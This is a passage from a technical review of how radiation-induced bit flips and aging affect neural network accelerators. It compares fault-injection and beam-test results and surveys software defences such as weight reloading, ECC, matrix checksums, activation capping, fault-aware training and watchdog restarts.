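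Results with ECC show the same difference between memory flips and other faults. On Kepler, turning ECC on raised the critical share of YOLOv1's silent errors from 8% to 61%, because the flips it repaired were mostly harmless and it left the blocks of wrong values. The team's two papers differ on how much the total fell. The longer one reports that silent errors fell by 21%, while the conference version, *Characterizing Deep Neural Networks Neutrons-Induced Error Model* (2022), reports that they fell to 21% of the original rate. The conference figure is more plausible. For every 100 silent errors without ECC, eight would be critical. With ECC, the conference figure implies about 13 critical errors, and the longer paper's figure implies 48, a sixfold increase that is hard to explain.

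These results do not transfer directly to every embedded accelerator. On Google's Coral, more than half of corrupted outputs contained only one wrong value.

### Single flips can also be too harsh

On a systolic array, Tonetto and colleagues found the opposite bias. They ran ten 8-bit image classifiers and injected almost 42 million faults, some into values in the software and others into the simulated circuit. On average, 2.98% of the software faults changed the predicted class, compared with 0.55% of the circuit faults.

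Software injection starts with a value that is already wrong, so it skips all the masking inside the hardware. In the array, a flipped weight has no effect while the unit multiplies it by zero, and a flip near the end of a row affects only the few units after it. In the GPU study, by contrast, simulating only single flips missed the most damaging faults. Tonetto and colleagues had no beam results, so their comparison shows how much the level of injection matters, but not which rate a real chip would have.

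If software injection always overstated the danger by the same factor, it could still show which network is safest. It does not:

| Network | Changed class, software injection | Changed class, circuit injection |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (a vision transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |

DeiT-T seems almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 when faults are injected in software, but it is slightly less vulnerable when they are injected in the circuit. Papadimitriou and Gizopoulos found similar reversals for ordinary programs on Arm processors. In some cases, software protection seemed to reduce vulnerability by a factor of up to 3.8, but was found to increase it by up to 30% when the analysis included the hardware.

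Changing a single weight also cannot reproduce some faults in control circuits. In the array that Tonetto and colleagues simulated, each unit has a signal that controls when it takes over the running sum from the unit above. If a particle switches this signal on at the wrong moment, the error travels down the column and corrupts every unit below.

*Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) leaves out faults in the control circuits. It assumes that the hardware protects these circuits, on the grounds that they take up little of the chip. In Arm's Ethos-U55, however, a control unit was the most vulnerable part. The 2025 paper also ignores cases where one particle flips several bits.

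Researchers sometimes choose the number and position of bit flips for convenience. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) gives every weight or activation the same independent chance of corruption and includes settings for the lowest bit, higher bits and the sign bit. Such settings are useful for comparing designs under stress, but they do not describe a particular environment. With a one-in-a-thousand chance, about 570 of the 568,474 constants in the ResNet-20 accelerator would change at once. At the rate estimated earlier for an aircraft, one flip every 90 hours, 570 flips would take nearly six years to accumulate, assuming nobody reloaded the network.

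### Counting errors in a beam

Beam results are the standard for judging simulations, but they have errors of their own. Particle strikes are random and independent, so the number of events in a test follows a Poisson distribution. If a test records only a few, the true average could be very different:

| Events recorded | 95% interval for the true average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 2 | 0.24 to 7.2 |
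| 10 | 4.8 to 18 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 |

A fivefold gap between simulation and beam therefore means little if the beam produced two errors, but a great deal if it produced 100.

Whether it is practical to collect 100 critical errors in a beam test depends on the network. At ChipIR's usual flux and the error rates measured on the Coral, the object detector MobileDet would need about three hours in the beam. The classifier Inception v4 would need an uninterrupted month because radiation rarely changes its classifications.

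The table also applies only if every event is a separate fault. A flipped bit that stays in memory can corrupt several inferences in a row. Treating the Tensil board's 39 wrong answers as 39 events would give an interval of 28 to 53, which looks precise, but if one fault caused them all, the correct interval is 0.03 to 5.6. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reloading the chip after every error or by counting only the first error in each series.

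The GPU and Arm teams kept their error rates below one per 1,000 runs to avoid counting two particle strikes as one error.

The particles also differ from those in the field. ChipIR's neutrons have roughly the right mix of energies for testing devices used on the ground, but proton and heavy-ion tests usually use one energy at a time, while particles of many kinds hit a satellite from all directions. Bodmann and colleagues add that laboratories cannot count particles exactly, and that a beam may hit other parts of the test board and cause crashes unrelated to the processor.

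The GPU teams gave their error rates only in relative units, to protect commercially sensitive information. Readers can use these rates to compare programs on the same chip, but not to calculate how often a product would fail.

### No beam for aging

A particle beam speeds up radiation testing by delivering more particles without changing what each one does, while any method of speeding up wear also changes the conditions in which it happens. To test for wear, manufacturers rely on accelerated life testing, the heat-and-voltage tests described earlier.

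Accelerated aging tests save much less time than accelerated neutron tests, since the ChipIR beamline speeds up neutron exposure almost a billion times. With the usual activation energy of 0.7 eV, a chip at 125 °C ages about 78 times as fast as one at 55 °C, so ten years of wear takes 47 days. If each extra 0.1 V shortens life by a factor of 2.7, as Microchip estimates for its processors, adding 0.2 V would reduce this to about six days.

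A common qualification test runs 231 chips for 1,000 hours at 125 °C. Even if none fails, the true failure rate may not be zero. As with particle strikes, the 95% upper limit is about three failures:

231 × 1,000 hours × 78 ≈ 18 million hours at 55 °C

3 ÷ 18 million hours ≈ 167 FIT.

Manufacturers often use 60% confidence instead, which replaces the 3 with 0.92 and gives 51 FIT. A data sheet can therefore list very different rates for the same failure-free test, depending on the confidence level used.

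Stress tests are good at exposing weak chips and comparing manufacturing processes, but they do not reproduce ten years of use exactly. Heat speeds up some kinds of wear more than others. Electromigration in copper, with an activation energy of 0.9 eV, speeds up by a factor of about 270, compared with 78 for wear at 0.7 eV. A heated chip may therefore have badly worn wires but only slightly worn transistors. Too much voltage can break an oxide layer that would have survived normal use. Transistors also partly recover after the stress ends, so a late measurement misses some of the wear.

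Accelerated aging tests normally check only whether a chip still meets its specification. To test whether a neural network on the chip still gives the same answers, researchers could take chips out of the oven at intervals, run a network at the normal voltage and clock speed, and then raise the clock speed until the predictions change. This would show how much timing margin is left and whether accuracy then collapses as suddenly as it does in aging simulations.

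## What software can detect and repair

The owner of a commercial chip cannot add ECC to its memory or a third copy of its registers, but can choose what software runs on it. Different faults need different software:

| Measure | Brief upset in a calculation | Flipped bit in a stored weight | Stuck bit in a multiplier | Crash or hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reloading weights | – | repairs | – | – |
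| Memory code (ECC) | – | repairs single flips | – | – |
| Checksum on matrix products | detects | detects, if weight sums were stored beforehand | usually detects | – |
| Limits on activations | weakens | weakens | weakens | – |
| Second run on the same hardware | detects | – | – | – |
| Known test input | rarely detects | usually detects | usually detects | – |
| Watchdog with restarts | – | – | – | usually repairs |

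### Reloading weights from a clean copy

A program can repair a weight with a flipped bit by reloading it from a protected copy, for example in flash, where neutrons rarely change stored data. To save time, it can first compute a checksum, a short number derived from all the weights, and reload only if it differs from the stored checksum.

The benefit depends on the reload interval. In the earlier aircraft example, a bit flips in the ResNet-20 accelerator's constants about every 90 flight hours. With hourly reloads, a flipped bit lasts half an hour on average, so the constants are corrupt about 0.6% of the time. Reloading every minute lowers this to about 0.01%.

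The reload has to replace every copy of the model that the chip uses. Linux keeps recently read files in a page cache in DRAM, so a program that reopens the model file may receive a corrupted cached copy. Memon and colleagues note that their reload did not refresh the page cache, among other things. An accelerator may also keep its own copy. *Dependable Edge Tensor Processing Units for Space*, by Garrett, Roffe and George, focuses on this problem for models cached inside the Edge TPU. Checking the weights after loading reveals a bad source, as well as a damaged memory cell that cannot hold the right value.

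### Memory codes, where the chip has them

The standard error-correcting code (ECC) for memory adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, which takes 12.5% more storage. It corrects one flipped bit per 64-bit word and detects two. Owners of chips with ECC should check that it is on.

Memory can correct a word as the processor reads it but leave the wrong bit stored, as the on-chip memory does on the board that Memon and colleagues tested. If a second bit in that word flips, the error-correcting code (ECC) can no longer correct the word. Scrubbing prevents this by regularly reading each word and writing the corrected value back. In neutron and proton tests of *Trikarenos* (2024), a custom fault-tolerant chip, scrubbing corrected every fault in the ECC-protected memory.

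ECC can also cause more crashes. *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training* (Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues, 2025) reports a neutron test of an Nvidia RTX A2000, a workstation graphics card. With an ordinary image classifier, ECC cut tolerable corruption by 58% but tripled the rate of crashes and hangs. About 73% of the crashes and hangs with ECC on happened because the GPU stopped when it found two flipped bits. Stopping is better than a wrong answer for a car that can move to a safe state, but it may be dangerous for a drone in flight.

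Without ECC, software can keep extra copies of the most important bits. Baldi and colleagues tested which weight bits mattered in several versions of their particle-detector network. In a large, accurate version, 6% of the bits made the results worse when flipped, but in a small version, all of them did. A network shrunk to save memory may therefore need every bit protected.

### Checksums on matrix products

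Reloading and ECC protect stored numbers, but a particle can also disturb the arithmetic. Most of a network's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which software can check by adding up rows or columns. For example, multiplying two sets of inputs, (1, 2) and (3, 4), by a weight matrix with the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8) should give a matrix with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026), a study of errors in language models, describes the usual check. The program adds the inputs column by column, which gives (4, 6), and multiplies the result by the weights:

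4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62

4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72.

The columns of the product should have the same sums, and they do: 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72. If a particle turns the 22 into 86, the second column adds up to 136, which is 64 too high.

A similar check on the rows locates the error. The weight rows add up to 11 and 15, so the first row of the product should add up to 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41. It adds up to 105, again 64 too high. The error must be in the entry where the first row and second column meet, and subtracting 64 from that entry repairs it.

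The column check misses a corrupted weight. If the stored 7 becomes 71, the first column of the product adds up to 446, which matches the predicted sum because the prediction uses the same wrong weight. The row check catches the error if the program calculated the sums 11 and 15 before the fault and kept them safe, because the first row of the product now adds up to 169 instead of 41.

For a convolutional layer with 16 filters, the row check amounts to a 17th filter whose weights are the sums of the other 16, so it needs about 6% more multiplications. The total overhead can be higher because the check also reads more memory. To reduce this overhead, *Not All Errors Are Equal* checks only selected calculations in a language model, and reports that this recovers most of the lost accuracy with a fraction of the overhead of full checking.

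These checks suit integers because the two sums match exactly unless there is a fault. Floating-point sums differ slightly even without a fault, because the chip rounds them in a different order. The program therefore has to ignore small differences, so it misses small errors. *V-ABFT* (2026) uses the spread of the data to calculate how large a difference to ignore, and its checks slowed matrix multiplication on Ascend accelerators by about 12%. *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) examines false alarms and missed errors in the 16-bit format bfloat16.

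A checksum of 8-bit weights may need more than eight bits. *TR-ABFT* (2026), by Hua, Bai and colleagues, is a software method for 8-bit accelerators in spacecraft. According to *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026), it keeps only the checksum's remainder after division by 239, which fits in eight bits. A single flipped bit changes the sum by a power of two, which is never a multiple of 239, so the remainder always changes.

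Checksum code must read the sums before the chip applies ReLU and rounding, because those steps do not preserve totals. An owner can add this code to a program for a microcontroller or GPU, but not easily to a closed accelerator such as the Coral. Checksums also miss errors in steps other than matrix multiplication.

### Limits on activation values

The largest errors are the most dangerous for a classifier, so capping every activation is a simple defence. ReLU6, a common variant of ReLU, replaces anything above 6 with 6. When a flipped exponent bit turns an activation of 2 into an enormous number, ReLU6 outputs 6. If the next layer multiplies this by 0.5, its sum is too high by only 2.

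If capping activations still leaves an error of 2 in the output, a classifier whose top score leads by 5 would choose the right class, but a network that estimates distance in metres might be two metres off. A low cap can also cut off large activations that regression needs, even when there is no fault. In simulations by Ma and Bloom with 8-bit weights and six regression tasks, two clipping methods reduced the extra error from bit flips by only 1 to 2% on average. Quantization had already removed the most extreme values.

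Capping activations adds almost no running time, but the network usually has to be trained with the cap in place. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured the effect of capping in ResNet-44, a floating-point classifier, by corrupting layer outputs in simulation. The faults lowered accuracy by 18.2 percentage points in the original network and by 10.6 points with ReLU6, which caps activations at 6.

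### Training with simulated faults

Fault-aware training teaches a network to tolerate faults by corrupting some of its weights or activations at each training step while training it to give the right answer anyway. *FAT* (Zahid and Gambardella, 2020) applied this method to quantized networks by injecting errors into their convolutional layers. *Mitigating multiple single-event upsets during deep neural network inference using fault-aware training* (2025) found in simulation that networks trained this way withstood up to three times as many faults as ordinary ones.

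The method adds no work at run time, but the owner needs the training data, and the network may become slightly less accurate. It makes faults less likely to cause wrong predictions but does not detect or repair them.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested the method in a neutron beam. Their network, DieHardNet, combines fault-aware training with ReLU6, reordered layers and a filter that removes "not a number" values. Without faults, it classified 91.3% of pictures correctly, compared with 92.2% for the original network.

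| Test | Critical corruption, compared with the original network |
|---|---|
| Simulated faults, ten classes | 99% lower |
| Simulated faults, 100 classes | 83% lower |
| Neutrons, Quadro P2000 | 72% lower |
| Neutrons, RTX A2000 with ECC | 63% lower |
| Neutrons, RTX A2000 without ECC | 16% lower |

The paper's claim of an improvement of up to 100 times is based on its best simulated result, a reduction in critical errors from 10.65% to 0.10%. With 2,000 injected faults per network, 0.10% is two critical errors, so the true improvement could be from about 30-fold to several hundred-fold. The simulation changed only the results of floating-point instructions, whereas neutrons can hit any part of the chip. On the RTX A2000 without ECC, DieHardNet had 35% more tolerable corruption than the original. The team attributes this to DieHardNet's filter, which uses more of the unprotected registers.

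Reloading the weights cannot fix permanent faults such as stuck memory cells, so *FAQ* (Hanif and Shafique, 2023) adapts the quantized weights to the damage. For example, if bit 1 of a stored weight is stuck at 1, the weight 5 (00000101) is read as 7 (00000111). Storing 6 (00000110) instead halves the error. In simulations, the method restored much of the lost accuracy without retraining, but it requires knowing which cells are faulty.

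### Rebuilding weights without a clean copy

In October 2026, Ma and Bloom proposed a way to repair weights without storing a second copy. During training, they push each row of weights towards a combination of 32 fixed cosine waves. A damaged weight then tends to stand out from the pattern in its row. At run time, the repair has three steps:

1. The program finds the combination of waves closest to the row.
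2. If one weight deviates far more than the others, it treats the row as damaged and sets the outlying weights to zero.
3. It fits the waves again and takes the missing weights from the new fit.

The repair is approximate because the second fit treats a missing weight as zero. In a row of 200 weights, it typically restores about 84% of the missing weight's value. The program applies a similar repair to activations, which corrects some of the damage that the weight repair leaves.

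Ma and Bloom simulated bit flips in six small networks for regression tasks, such as estimating house prices or the remaining life of jet engines. They measured how many bits could flip before a network's typical error rose by a given amount. If bits flip at a constant rate, the time allowed between reloads is proportional to this number. The table gives the median increase in that time compared with an unprotected network.

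| Permitted rise in error | Standard memory code | Rebuilt weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.62 times | 2.04 times |
| 10% | 1.43 times | 2.06 times |
| 50% | 1.07 times | 1.96 times |

The comparison depends on how often one particle flips several bits, because the standard memory code can correct only one flipped bit per word. Ma and Bloom assumed that 33% of strikes flip several bits. When they assumed 10% instead, the code allowed longer intervals than their method at the 5% limit. In the 1996 Saab flight experiment the share was 2%, though it is higher in denser modern memory.

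The repair takes 2.5 to 3.4 times as much arithmetic as normal inference if the program processes one input at a time and repairs the weights every 256 inferences. Repairing them before every inference would take about 130 times as much. Even without faults, the networks' error increased by a median of 0.3%, and one network's error rose by 11.8%. Adding the method to a finished network requires retraining it.

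The simulated faults affected only stored weights and biases, not activations, instructions or the scales that convert integers back to real values. The method rarely detected flips in bit 6, which caused almost a third of the damage from single flips. It also flagged about 9% of undamaged rows. Ma and Bloom did not test what happens when the program repeatedly writes unneeded repairs to undamaged rows back to memory.

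Few owners need the longer interval. At a typical rate for low Earth orbit, one flip per million bits per day, even the most sensitive of the six networks would take 1.7 years to reach the 5% limit without protection. Ma and Bloom consider the method unnecessary in aircraft and on the ground. It makes more sense where radiation is intense or the device has no clean copy to reload. But these are medians, and a single unlucky flip can do serious damage much sooner.

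### Running an inference twice

A program can run the same input twice and compare the outputs. If a particle briefly disturbed one run, the outputs will probably differ, and a third run can identify the correct one. This takes slightly more than twice the normal time if the program does the third run only when the first two outputs differ.

Comparing two runs on the same hardware usually misses a persistent fault, because a stuck multiplier or corrupted weight tends to produce the same wrong output both times. In the 2021 neutron test of FPGAs by Libano and colleagues, every error persisted when the team ran the same image again, so this comparison would have caught none of them. In NASA's 2024 proton test of the SAKURA-I card, most output errors were brief, but three of the four runs with wrong objects had persistent errors, which a second run is less likely to expose.

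Repeating only the most exposed layer takes less computation than repeating the whole network. In the vision transformers that Coelho and colleagues tested on the Coral, that layer is patch embedding, which does much less arithmetic than the transformer layers. On the Coral, the owner would have to split the network into two programs to compare the layer's results. The neutron test identified the weak layer but did not measure how much repeating it would help.

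Separately stored networks can also expose corrupted weights. *NAPER* (2025) combines several models and keeps producing answers while it repairs a damaged one. In tests with bit flips, it was about 40% faster and 4.2% more accurate than running three identical copies. A stuck multiplier could still affect every model that uses it, so occasionally running a network on the main processor is a better check of the accelerator.

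### Exposing fewer values to radiation

On a small microcontroller, even running the network a second time may take too long. In *A Lightweight Mitigation Technique for Resource-constrained Devices Executing DNN Inference Models*, Gava, Hanneman and colleagues (2023) instead limited the compiler to five general-purpose registers for the network's first convolutional layer. With fewer values in registers, a particle is less likely to hit one that matters. The program had to move data to and from memory more often, which made inference 32% slower.

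The team tested two commercial Arm processors with 14 MeV neutrons:

| Processor and date | Version | Neutrons per cm² | Tolerable corruption | Critical corruption | Crashes and hangs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex-M4, November 2021 | normal | 2.29 × 10¹⁰ | 103 | 6 | 42 |
| Cortex-M4, November 2021 | fewer registers | 3.18 × 10¹⁰ | 22 | 4 | 50 |
| Cortex-M7, July 2022 | normal | 1.98 × 10¹⁰ | 12 | 6 | 28 |
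| Cortex-M7, July 2022 | fewer registers | 3.16 × 10¹⁰ | 24 | 2 | 19 |

The paper's main result is an 83% lower rate of silent corruption on the M4, but almost all of that reduction was in tolerable errors. On the M7, the total rate hardly changed. Across both processors, the normal version had 12 critical errors and the modified version had six, even though it received 48% more neutrons. If the method had no effect, a result this favourable would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

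*C-SMART* also reduces exposure by skipping multiplications by zero when doing so is worthwhile. It improved reliability in a neutron test of a commercial Arm processor at ChipIR.

### Test inputs with known answers

A program can detect a persistent fault by occasionally running an input whose correct output is already known. One test per 100 inferences takes about 1% of computing time. On the Tensil board, testing at this rate would have limited a series of wrong answers to about 2.3 seconds, unless the test picture showed a bird, which the faulty board classified correctly.

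Several test pictures are better than one because some stuck bits affect only certain inputs. Comparing all the scores also reveals damage that has not yet changed the predicted class. The device has to protect the test pictures and expected scores from radiation. To detect wear, the tests should also run when the chip is hot and busy, because signals are most likely to arrive late then. The tests will usually miss a brief upset because it ends before the next test.

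Memon and colleagues also suggest a less computationally intensive check, which counts how often each class appears. A camera that suddenly reports the same object in every frame may have a fault. Normal scenes can also be monotonous, so the program should then run a known test input. The team did not test either check in the beam.

### Watchdogs and staged restarts

A watchdog catches hangs but not wrong answers. It needs a limit on how long the program may wait for the accelerator. The driver on the Tensil board had no such limit, so a stalled accelerator would have looked like any other hang.

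Recovery should begin with the quickest action likely to help and continue only if the fault remains. Memon and colleagues describe what each action refreshes on their board:

| Action | What it refreshes | What may remain corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Restart the program | the program's own data | Linux, drivers, other DRAM, FPGA circuits |
| Reload the FPGA and model | FPGA circuits and memory, weights, instructions | Linux, its page cache, other DRAM |
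| Reboot Linux | the operating system and start-up software | damaged memory cells, corrupted files in storage |
| Cut and restore the power | the broadest range of circuits | permanent damage, corrupted files in storage |

If the program has crashed, a restart is the natural first step. If the program is running but fails a known test input, reloading the model is a better first step. After each action, the device should run the test again before resuming work. Memon and colleagues derived this order from what each action refreshes, but did not compare it with other recovery methods.

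Each further step interrupts operation for longer. A one-minute reboot may be acceptable for a satellite camera but not for a drone in flight. If the test still fails after a power cycle, the cause may be permanent damage or a corrupted file. Reinstalling the software from a verified copy can rule out corruption. If a circuit is worn, the owner can try running it at a slower clock speed or using a network trained to tolerate its errors before replacing the device.
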